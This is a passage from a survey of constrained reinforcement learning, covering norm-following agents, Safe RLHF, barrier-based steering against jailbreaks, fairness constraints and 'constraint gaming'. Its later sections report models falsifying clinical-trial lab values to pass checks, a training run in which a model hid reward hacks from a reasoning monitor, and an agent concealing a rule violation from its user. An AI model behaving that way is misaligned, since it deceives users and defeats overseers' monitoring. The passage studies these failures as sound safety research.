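In one example, a self-driving taxi must not stop on the road. The taxi company's side argues that taxis are exempt, and the police side replies that the exemption does not apply if there is a parking space nearby. The program treats these as arguments that attack one another and calculates which survive. If there is a parking space nearby, the exemption fails and the prohibition applies, so the program counts one violation if the taxi stops on the road.

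Like Neufeld's agent, the taxi keeps separate estimates of reward and violations. Suppose a customer is waiting, there is a parking space nearby and the speed limit is 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive to the parking space at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive there at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive there at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi rejects the actions that involve a violation and drives at 50. A bolt with a penalty of 30 would have let it stop on the road, since $100-30$ is more than 60. Alcaraz argues against penalties because, if rewards have no upper limit, some reward may always be large enough to justify a violation. Giving absolute priority to avoiding violations is closer to a constraint, and it still ranks the options when every action breaks a norm. It also brings back the problem of the car in the garage. Alcaraz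 offers a variant that tolerates a small number of expected violations, but the tolerance resets at each decision, so small risks could add up over a long run.

The experiments used a 10-by-10 grid with three norms: no driving on the pavement, no speeding and no stopping on the road. Training took two million steps, or about ten minutes on a laptop. In the basic task, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without breaking a norm, losing the other two because its clock was too coarse. In a different layout, with a tolerance of one violation, it took a short cut across the pavement.

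In a version without a penalty for waiting before the pickup, the taxi earned the maximum of 140.5 points, again without a violation. It waited until evening, when a taxi with a passenger counted as late and was therefore allowed to speed. Alcaraz calls this "norm avoidance" and proposes tracking whether the agent itself caused the exception. An agent using the best version of this remedy chose the behaviour Alcaraz considered correct in all six very small test cases, while an agent that only maximised reward did so in one.

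Evaluating the arguments is fast, taking about six milliseconds for a graph with 2,000 arguments and 13,000 attacks. Learning is harder to scale, because the taxi stores its estimates in a table, and Alcaraz leaves a version with neural networks to future work. Somebody must also supply the facts the arguments depend on, such as whether there is a parking space nearby.

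## Harmlessness as a constraint on language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This makes it a policy like the others discussed above. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and a trajectory is a complete answer. Companies usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn such a model into a chatbot. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot to write answers that the second model scores highly.

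A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) scores the two separately and makes harm a constraint.

### Two learned scores and a limit

Their annotators labelled each answer harmful or harmless by checking it against 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They also ranked answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model $R$ learned from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model $C$ learned from the harm rankings and the labels together, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below it. With prompt $x$, answer $y$ and limit $-d$, the problem is

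$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le -d .$$

This is a CMDP in which the reward and the cost are both assigned at the last token. The cost limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every answer, but they found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. A strict guarantee may be impossible, because a language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so some harmful answer remains possible unless something blocks it.

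A constraint on the average cost is much weaker. Suppose 90% of prompts are harmless questions, such as ones about cooking, and their answers have an average cost of −5. The answers to the other 10% could then have an average cost of +15, far into the harmful range, and the overall average would still be −3. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". The coin-tossing bank had a similar problem, but here very safe answers to some users make up for harmful answers to others.

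### Adjusting the multiplier

Dai and colleagues use Lagrangian training, but their multiplier rises and falls in proportion to its size:

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\text{average cost} + d\big).$$

In the last round, $\alpha$ was 0.04 and $\lambda$ started at 1. If the average cost is −1, two points above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.08. If $\lambda$ has already reached 10, the same excess more than doubles it, to 22. The effect on the chatbot is smaller because the method also divides the combined objective by $1+\lambda$, so in the second case the share of the weight on harm rises only from 91% to 96%.

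They started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and trained it for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's answer to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The constraint alone does not explain this improvement, since each round also brought new annotations, and from the second round researchers added prompts written to provoke harmful answers. A comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100, with GPT-4 as the judge, tests the constraint better. The very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjustable multiplier.

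The cost model put 96% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds. It correctly picked the more harmful of two answers about three quarters of the time. The annotators agreed on only 67% of safety judgements. The limit therefore applies to an imperfect estimate of harmfulness, which people often disagree about.

Several later methods try to strengthen the guarantee:

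- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes training that provides one.
- *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the chatbot's work as a continuing series of interactions, where Dai and colleagues trained on single questions. It proves that its training converges to the best permitted policy, and it learns from human comparisons without fitting a reward model.
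- *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy that runs during training to meet the harm limits, with high probability. This includes the slightly altered versions of the chatbot that such methods try out on human raters.

All three still define harm through human judgements of text, and a policy can give unsafe answers even when it is guaranteed to meet its limit.

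### Objections to the multiplier and the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticise both parts of the method in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They object that the multiplier needs continual tuning, can make training unstable, and secures the constraint only on average over training rounds, as with the repair crew.

They also argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to words more than to meaning. In one example, the chatbot refuses to help a user get into government databases and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical". The Safe RLHF model scored this refusal 0.70, which counts as unsafe, while their own cost model scored it 0.35.

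They blame the ranking data. Five answers to one prompt produce ten comparisons but need only five labels, so the rankings could outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's score above zero merely because another answer is even safer. They give an example where this happens. However, in the formula that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with the labels of both answers, so the labels count as often as the rankings. With that weighting, the safe answer in the example scores −0.45, correctly below zero, instead of +0.1.

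Their tests are stronger evidence. On 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, the original cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. Their own model, trained on only the labels from the same data, misclassified 22 safe answers and 8 unsafe ones. However, the original model's accuracy in this test was 58%, far below the 85% or more that Dai and colleagues reported, so the two groups may have used different versions of the model or read its scores differently.

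### A penalty that starts at the limit

Pandit and colleagues replace the multiplier with a fixed weight on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] - d\big).$$

Here $d$ is the limit itself. This avoids the main weakness of the fixed penalties in the first section. In the example of the marginal applicants, no weight on risk itself singled out the best permitted policy, but every weight greater than 1 does if the penalty applies only to risk above zero.

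They prove that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and the weight is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. The proof also requires rewards to be at least zero. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the weight must be twice as large. With rewards from 0 to 10 and an allowed excess of 0.1, the weight must be at least 100. The theorem applies only to the best policy, which training may not find.

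Choosing a weight also still takes trial and error. In their tests, a weight of 30 brought every answer within the limit, according to their cost model, but made many answers much less helpful. In theory, a larger weight should not reduce helpfulness once the constraint holds. A likely explanation is that training works with noisy estimates of the average cost and overcorrects.

The guarantee is still about an average, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, because they take the maximum after averaging. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1. If the limit on the average were 0.5, a chatbot could score 1 on half its answers and 0 on the rest without penalty. Taking the maximum for each answer before averaging would prevent this, but Pandit and colleagues expect training against the worst answers to be brittle.

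To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained four chatbots and had people judge the answers:

| Cost model | Training method | Safe answers | Safe and helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| Pandit and colleagues | Fixed penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

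Changing the cost model helped more than changing the training method, and changing both helped far more than the two separate gains would suggest. The researchers took the prompts from their own collection, which also supplied the cost model's training examples, so the test may favour their method. On 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the method's answers to Safe RLHF's by a smaller margin, 54% to 46% for helpfulness and 59% to 41% for harmlessness, with ties split equally.

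The difference was largest for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, for instance by presenting a harmful request as fiction. Their chatbot answered 106 of 120 new jailbreak prompts safely, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF's chatbot. But they scored the answers with their own cost model, which they had trained their chatbot to satisfy.

They also offer a guarantee for single answers. The chatbot writes several candidates, and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any cost above the limit. If at least one candidate is within the limit and the penalty's weight is large enough, the chosen answer exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. With ten candidates for each of 80 prompts, an expert judged 76 of the chosen answers safe, compared with 49 when Safe RLHF's chatbot wrote the candidates. In the other four cases,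 either every candidate was harmful or the cost model had scored a harmful one as within the limit.

### Filtering tokens and steering activations

Other methods intervene while the model is writing. One is CBF-LLM (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), which *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites as an earlier safety filter based on barrier functions. In a filter that works on the text itself, the state is the text so far, and a classifier's score for that text serves as $h$. If the text scores 0.8 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the filter rules out any next token that would bring the score below 0.4, and the model chooses among the rest.

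If the text starts with a score of at least zero and at least one token passes at every step, the score never falls below zero on any run, but the text can still be harmful if the classifier is wrong. The classifier also has to score unfinished sentences, and an opening such as "Some people believe that" can lead to a slur or to a rebuttal of one.

Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier Steering*, apply barriers inside the model instead. Their method, BarrierSteer, takes as its state the hidden state, a long list of numbers that one of the model's middle layers computes from the text so far. It works in three steps:

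1. Run the model on answers labelled safe or unsafe, and record the hidden state at each token. Every token of an unsafe answer counts as unsafe, even its harmless opening words.
2. Train a small neural network to give safe hidden states a score of at least zero and unsafe ones a score below zero. This network is the barrier function.
3. While the model writes, check the score at each token. If it is below zero, make the smallest change to the hidden state's movement that satisfies the barrier condition.

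Tran and colleagues prove that a hidden state inside the learned safe region stays there, and that one outside it moves back. The proof simplifies how the hidden state moves from one token to the next. The return can be slow. At the steering strength in their main tests, $\alpha = 0.01$, the condition requires the state to recover only 1% of the remaining shortfall per token, so halving the shortfall could take 69 tokens. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers hidden states, not text, and that it depends on the network having learned the right boundary.

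They tested four models on 80 kinds of harmful request that the barrier had not been trained on, using nine standard attack methods. They also used an adaptive attack, which adjusts itself to the defence. Each cell gives the result without and with BarrierSteer:

| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
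| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 28% → 32% | 74% → 74% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20% → 21% | 64% → 63% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 42% → 43% | 21% → 21% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 28% → 29% | 25% → 13% |

The nine standard attacks almost never succeeded, but the barrier's training data included examples of all of them. It did not include the adaptive attack, which still worked more than half the time on Gemma, though its success rate varied widely between training runs. Tran and colleagues say that the method preserves the models' abilities. This is true of three models, but Qwen solved only about half as many maths problems as before. The models are also small by current standards, and the study used another learned classifier to determine which attacks had succeeded.

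Stronger steering stops more attacks but makes the model much less useful. With $\alpha = 0.3$, only 1.3% of adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded, but it refused 70% of harmless prompts, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 56% to 44%.

BarrierSteer can combine barriers for different harms. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers separately, one for each category of risk, and merged them into a single function that is positive only if all 14 are positive. Qwen gave harmful answers to 23% of the test prompts without steering, an average of 4.7% with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14. The correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for the closest earlier method.

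### Leaving room for error

A barrier allows the score to come arbitrarily close to the limit, where a small mistake by the classifier could matter. Singh and colleagues therefore combine barriers with Lyapunov functions to keep the score at a distance. Let $h$ be the toxicity limit minus the toxicity score, and $\varepsilon$ the required margin. One of their functions is

$$V(h) = \log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}.$$

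With a margin of 0.1, $V$ is 0.4 at $h = 0.3$ and 2.4 at $h = 0.11$, and it grows without limit as $h$ approaches 0.1. A controller that keeps $V$ finite therefore never lets $h$ reach the margin. If $h$ falls below a chosen comfortable level, the controller must also bring $V$ back down towards its value at that level.

The state consists of the internal representations of all the tokens. Singh and colleagues treat the network's layers as continuous time. Their controller adjusts the first token's representation to influence the last one's, which the toxicity classifier scores. They prove that $h$ never falls below the lower of its starting value and the comfortable level. The proof requires a smooth classifier, a controller that can act continuously and as strongly as necessary, and an initial state that is not already moving toward the margin too fast. The guarantee also holds only while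 the controller can still influence the score.

Singh and colleagues simulated two tokens, each a point on a circle, and defined "toxicity" as the distance from a fixed safe direction. The limit was 0.5, the margin 0.1 and the comfortable level 0.3. In 150 runs, their method's median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier. Neither method crossed the limit, but two of the 150 runs broke the margin, probably because the simulated controller acted at intervals instead of continuously. Their method also used 56 times as much control effort as the ordinary barrier. When they added disturbances of up to 0.1 to the controller's input, toxicity crossed the limit in 18% of runs, compared with 55% for the ordinary barrier. They make no claims about deployed language models.

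The margin can allow for errors in the score. If a smooth copy of a classifier always scores within 0.03 of the original, a margin of 0.1 on the copy leaves a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. The margin could also cover the original classifier's own mistakes, but only if somebody could bound them for every possible text. An accuracy of 85% on a test set does not give such a bound, and jailbreaks are attempts to find the texts that a safety system gets wrong.

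Another approach is to train against a range of possible objectives. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for the policy that performs best under the least favorable objective within a set distance of the estimated one, and they test their algorithm on language model safety. This could protect a chatbot against moderate errors in the cost model. But if the cost model has missed an entire kind of harm, the correct objective may lie outside that range.

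### Harmful content and unequal treatment

None of these methods constrains fairness between groups. Two of Dai and colleagues' 14 categories are related, one covering hate speech and the other discrimination and stereotypes, but both apply to the content of a single answer. If a chatbot advises men to ask for a salary of $90,000 and equally qualified women to ask for $80,000, a cost model that reads one answer at a time has no basis for penalizing either answer, because each is polite and harmless on its own.

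A limit on such differences would fit the same framework. Suppose 80% of prompts come from group A and 20% from group B. Define the cost of an answer as its helpfulness score divided by 0.8 for group A, and as the negative of its score divided by 0.2 for group B. The average cost is then group A's average helpfulness minus group B's, and limiting both this average and its negative would keep the gap small. This is easier than in lending because a chatbot that answers single questions does not affect who asks them during training, whereas a bank's decisions change who qualifies later. But the developer would need to know which group each user belongs to, and the reward model's helpfulness scores would have to be equally accurate for both groups. If the model had been trained on ratings from annotators who thought $80,000 was good advice for a woman, it would score that advice as helpful and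 no gap would appear.

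## How a policy can meet a constraint and defeat its purpose

Constraint gaming means meeting a constraint as written while defeating its purpose. In the salary example, the chatbot could meet a limit on unequal helpfulness while still advising women to ask for less money. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that satisfy the constraint. It therefore tends to find the way of satisfying the constraint that loses the least reward. A bank might close an approval gap by assessing group B's applicants more carefully, or by rejecting more people from group A. If rejecting more people loses less reward, training will favour it.

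Researchers have observed some kinds of constraint gaming in trained systems, while others rest mainly on worked examples:

| How the policy meets the constraint | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Changing the denominator of a rate | Harmful form shown by construction; a mixed form observed in simulated inspections |
| Levelling down | Observed in classifiers and in small simulations |
| Concentrating violations in a few runs | Shown by construction |
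| Falsifying the records that a check relies on | Observed in language models working as agents |
| Moving behaviour out of sight | Observed in a language model and a simulated robot |

### Changing the denominator

In the vaccination task that Xu and colleagues used, the fairness measure is the gap between two groups in vaccinations per new infection. Suppose each group has received 10 vaccinations, and 20 people in group 1 and 10 in group 2 have caught the disease. There are several ways to close the gap:

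| Change | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Ten more vaccinations in group 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Ten fewer infections in group 1 | 10/10 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |
| Ten more infections in group 2 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Five fewer vaccinations in group 2 | 10/20 = 0.5 | 5/10 = 0.5 |

All four changes reduce the gap to zero, but the last two harm group 2 and help nobody. The reward in this task is the share of people who are not infected, so it offers some protection against such changes. However, if doses are scarce and the limit on the gap is tight, letting the disease spread in group 2 may lower the reward less than any other way of meeting the limit.

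Xu and colleagues' trained policies did not do this. In their vaccination test, the number of infections in each group barely depended on the policy, and the gap closed mainly because the policies shifted vaccinations from the better-served group to the other. Denominators mattered more in the harder inspection test described earlier. Incidents fell at the worst-served site but rose at the best-served one, and an agency would welcome only the first change.

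The extra reward for demand that Xu and colleagues suggest, mentioned in the section on lending, adds one term to their objective. If $D_1$ is the disadvantaged group's expected demand (the denominator of its rate), the program maximises

$$\text{expected reward} - w\,b(\pi)^2 + \zeta\,D_1(\pi),$$

where $\zeta$ is a weight. Because $D_1$ is an ordinary expected total, training only needs to add $\zeta$ times the demand advantage to the formula it already uses. They derived this version but did not train a policy with it, since they saw no dramatic fall in the disadvantaged group's demand without it. There is therefore no experimental evidence on how well it works.

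The term would also need changes before it could prevent the extra infections in the table. It rewards demand, which makes sense when demand means qualified applicants but not when it means infections. It applies only to the disadvantaged group, while the extra infections are in the better-served group. A designer could instead limit the expected number of infections in each group. This is an ordinary CMDP cost, so the designer can use it together with the limit on the gap.

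### Levelling down

Taking five vaccinations away from group 2 is an example of levelling down, achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object to levelling down when the loss to one group doesn't help the other. Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B. It could satisfy equal opportunity by finding only 70% in group A too. For every 100 people with cancer in group A, 20 more would go undiagnosed, and nobody in group B would benefit.

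Mittelstadt and colleagues trace the problem to fairness measures that consist only of a gap between groups. Training methods usually close the gap by raising the rate for one group and lowering it for the other, while trying to preserve overall accuracy. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default" because developers end up treating equality as the only thing that matters without having argued for that view.

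They give four reasons to reject levelling down:

- It harms people unnecessarily where accuracy is valuable in itself, as in medicine.
- It shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, and can weaken solidarity and add to stigma.
- It wastes an opportunity to improve the position of disadvantaged groups, which is the aim of equality law.
- It conflicts with many theories of distributive justice, including those that give priority to the worst off and those that require everyone to have enough.

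A strict egalitarian, who values equality even when nobody gains from it, could reject the last reason. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider possible justifications for levelling down. They conclude that developers do not currently collect or report the information needed to justify it, and that it could rarely be justified for the kinds of decision machine learning systems now make.

Their paper is about classifiers, but levelling down also happens in reinforcement learning. Several of the policies that Balakrishnan and colleagues trained under fairness constraints denied health subsidies to everyone. CPO, which achieved a small gap in lending but no profit, may be a milder case. However, the lending policy that Xu and colleagues trained raised approval rates among qualified applicants in both groups, so levelling down is not inevitable.

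As a remedy, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, write the condition as

$$H_g \le h \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $H_g$ is the harm to group $g$, such as the share of its cancers that the program misses, and $h$ is the most harm that anyone will accept. With $h = 15\%$, the program must find at least 85% of cancers in each group. It fails if it finds 70% in both, and passes if it finds 90% in one and 85% in the other. Missing more cancers in group A no longer helps it to comply. This is the same idea as the guaranteed minimum share for each district in the repair crew example.

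Goethals and colleagues add a qualification for cases where resources are limited. Suppose 100 people in each group have cancer and a clinic has 120 follow-up appointments. For simplicity, suppose every appointment goes to someone with cancer.

| Allocation | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Appointments unused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Levelling down | 40 | 40 | 40 |
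| Least harm to the worse-off group | 60 | 60 | 0 |

In the last row, group A loses 20 appointments, but they go to group B. Goethals and colleagues prove that if the number of places is fixed and selecting more members of a group always reduces the harm to it, minimising the harm to the worst-off group equalises harm across groups. In their view, levelling down when resources are limited means leaving some of those resources unused. Mittelstadt and Russell co-wrote both papers, so this one refines the original argument and is not an independent reply to it.

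An auditor can therefore learn more from a parity figure that comes with the total number of favourable decisions. If the gap has closed and the total has fallen well below capacity, the policy has probably levelled down.

Minimum rates also have weaknesses. If the harm is the share of police stops that are mistaken, the police can minimise it by stopping nobody. Goethals and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum number of selections in such cases. Closing a gap by helping only the disadvantaged group is also not always practical. They report that this is always possible for demographic parity, but that equal opportunity may require selecting everyone in that group. It may be impossible for equal precision, which compares the share of selected people in each group who were rightly selected.

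### Concentrating violations

Suppose a company runs the same maintenance policy in 100 factories, each of which should carry out 100 safety checks a year. An expectation constraint allows an average of one skipped check per factory. The policy meets this constraint exactly if every factory skips one check, but also if 99 factories skip none and the last one skips all 100.

Concentrating the violations in one factory can earn more reward than spreading them across the company. Suppose skipping a single check saves $100, but skipping all of a factory's checks saves $50,000 because the factory no longer needs an inspection team. Spreading the same number of violations across the company saves only $10,000. Since the average number of violations is the same either way, a training method that maximises expected reward would favour concentrating them.

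This example shows what the constraint permits, not what any trained system has done. The constraint does limit how concentrated violations can be. Since a run can't have a negative number of violations, an average of one per run means that at most 1% of runs can have 100 or more. But this does little to protect people who work at the one factory without any checks.

Capping skipped checks at one per factory would remove the problem. This may cost more than the average limit, because a factory where one check is impossible and another is very expensive would have to pay for the expensive one, even if another factory skipped none. If an occasional extra skipped check is acceptable, the company could keep the average limit and add a cap of, say, three per factory.

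### Falsifying the records

A check usually relies on data, and a program with access to the data can sometimes change them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models break stated rules when under pressure to reach a target. Each of its 40 scenarios gives a model a role, a set of ethical or legal rules, a task, and a simulated computer system with files and commands. Some of the automatic checks have deliberate loopholes. For example, a script may confirm that a safety log exists without testing whether its contents are genuine.

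In one scenario, a model recruits patients for a clinical trial and must invite only those who meet the medical criteria. The user wants at least 50 invitations a day, but only 30 of the 55 patients have a laboratory result of 10.0 or below, the limit for taking part. The other 25 all have a result of 10.5. MiniMax-M2.7 described these 25 results as likely data entry errors, without evidence, and replaced them with invented values between 5.1 and 7.5. All 55 patients would then pass the eligibility check, which defeats its purpose.

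Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, the user tells the model to reach the target, and in the other the user only says that reaching it would be desirable. The table gives the percentage of runs in which judges found an intentional violation, for five of the twelve models:

| Model | Target described as desirable | Target demanded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
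| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |

Most models broke the rules without a direct order. Each figure comes from about 40 runs, so small differences, such as the three-run gap between GPT-5.5's two figures, mean little. Newer models were not reliably better, since the violation rate rose in four product families and fell in five. In many cases, a model that had broken a rule later judged its own conduct unethical, so misunderstanding the rule does not explain all the violations.

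These figures cover more than constraint gaming, because they include runs in which the model simply ignored a rule as well as runs in which it fooled a check. The rules were also instructions in a prompt, not constraints imposed during training. The judges were four other language models, although at least three of them agreed in 96.5% of runs. Li and colleagues say that the benchmark can compare models but cannot estimate how often such incidents happen in real use.

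The results may also be out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the two companies' newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That report and Claude Opus 4.7's rate of zero suggest that giving a capable model a target doesn't inevitably lead to high rates. But a model could easily commit no violations in 80 runs and still commit them in other situations. Allowing for chance, Li and colleagues put the upper limit on Claude's failure rate across scenarios at 8.8%.

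### Moving behaviour out of sight

A policy can meet a limit on detected violations by committing fewer violations or by making them harder to detect. Suppose a model takes ten improper shortcuts a day and mentions nine of them in its written reasoning, which a monitor reads. The model could meet a limit of six detected shortcuts a day by mentioning only six, while still taking all ten.

Something similar happened in a training run that Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google was penalising a model for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without properly doing the task. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent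 Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking was declining. If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Hacking vocabulary fell much more than that, which suggests that the model also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

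In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalising the reasoning caused the fall, though it comes from comparing two runs. Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The run used a penalty, not a constraint, but a Lagrange multiplier on detected hacks would create the same pressure. A developer can avoid this by training on something else and using the monitor only to measure the policy. This leaves less information for training but makes the monitor's reports more trustworthy.

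A language model can also conceal a violation without any such penalty. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, a forum post, describes an agent, built from an official tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model recognised that a rule applied and that it could comply by refusing. It then broke the rule and hid this from the user. It also reasoned about what an evaluator could observe. This is a single case, so it does not show how common such behaviour is.

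### Whether a constraint can cure gaming

The policies discussed so far game a constraint, but some researchers use constraints to stop a policy from gaming its reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tests this with a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can carry patches to the bin one at a time or cover the dirt with a rug. Its reward depends on how many squares look clean to a cheap sensor, but the true objective is the number of patches that reach the bin.

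The robot can therefore raise the sensor's count without achieving anything, either by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. Osei adds a cost of 1 for each patch covered, and another 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt when the run ends. For every run,

$$P = T + C,$$

where $P$ is the increase in the sensor's count, $T$ is the number of patches delivered and $C$ is the total cost. This holds because a patch that no longer looks dirty must be covered, delivered or still in the robot's hands. A covered or undelivered patch adds 1 to both $P$ and $C$, a delivered one adds 1 to both $P$ and $T$, and an untouched one adds nothing.

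Osei trained one robot on the sensor's count alone and another with a penalty of 2 per unit of cost:

| | Sensor only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor count | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost reported | 2 | 1 |

The sensor gave both robots the same score, but only the second one cleaned anything. Osei concludes that the penalty eliminated both exploits, but the reported cost partly contradicts this. The second robot covered nothing, so its remaining cost of 1 means it was still holding a patch of dirt at the end. The first robot's figures are also slightly inconsistent. The count starts at 20, so a final count of 23 means three patches had disappeared from view, but the accounts include only two.

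The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were probably essential. In an earlier version of the method, newer experience gradually overwrote them, and the robot's deliveries fell towards the level of the robot without a penalty. A penalty for covering dirt removes the reason to cover it, but a robot that has never carried dirt to the bin still has to learn that doing so is worthwhile. Both robots were trained and tested on a single layout.

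The identity itself reveals a more general limit. Leaving aside discounting and some extra guidance that Osei gave both robots, a robot with penalty weight $\lambda$ maximises

$$P - \lambda C = T - (\lambda - 1)\,C .$$

The robot still gains reward by covering dirt if the penalty's weight is below 1. At a weight of exactly 1, the penalised reward is $P - C$, which equals the true objective $T$. The robot was never given $T$ directly as a reward, but anyone who can measure both $P$ and $C$ can calculate it. The penalty worked because the designer could observe exactly what the cheap sensor missed, so the designer could have rewarded deliveries in the first place.

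Osei also shows that a hard cap of $K$ on the cost of each run guarantees $T \ge P - K$ in that run. With a cap of 1, a robot that makes all four patches disappear from view must have delivered at least three. Because the cap applies to every run, the robot also cannot concentrate its violations in a few runs. The cap would not force the robot to work, since a robot that never moves has $P = 0$ and $C = 0$ and satisfies any cap. Osei has not yet tested the hard cap.

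The guarantee holds only if the list of exploits is complete. Osei wrote the cost to target the two exploits that the first robot had found. If the robot could also push dirt off the edge of the grid, the sensor's count would rise by 1 for each patch while the cost stayed at zero, so the robot could reach a perfect score within any cap without delivering anything. Osei acknowledges that the identity requires every patch to end in one of three ways, and does not claim that it would hold in other environments.

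A developer could respond by repeatedly training a policy, looking for exploits and adding a constraint against each one. Each round would remove the exploits that somebody had noticed. But if both the search and the constraints relied on the model's own account of its work, as the penalty did in Google's run, the developer could find fewer exploits in later rounds while the model used more that it never mentioned.

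## Who sets the constraint, and from what evidence

Osei could write a cost for covering dirt because the robot's purpose was clear and the simulator recorded every patch. A designer who wants a program to respect a social norm usually has only a law, a custom, or records of past decisions to work from. Governments impose some norms, such as lending rules for banks, but *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* points out that research on fair reinforcement learning tends to assume that decision makers will adopt its constraints.

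### From a water law to a number

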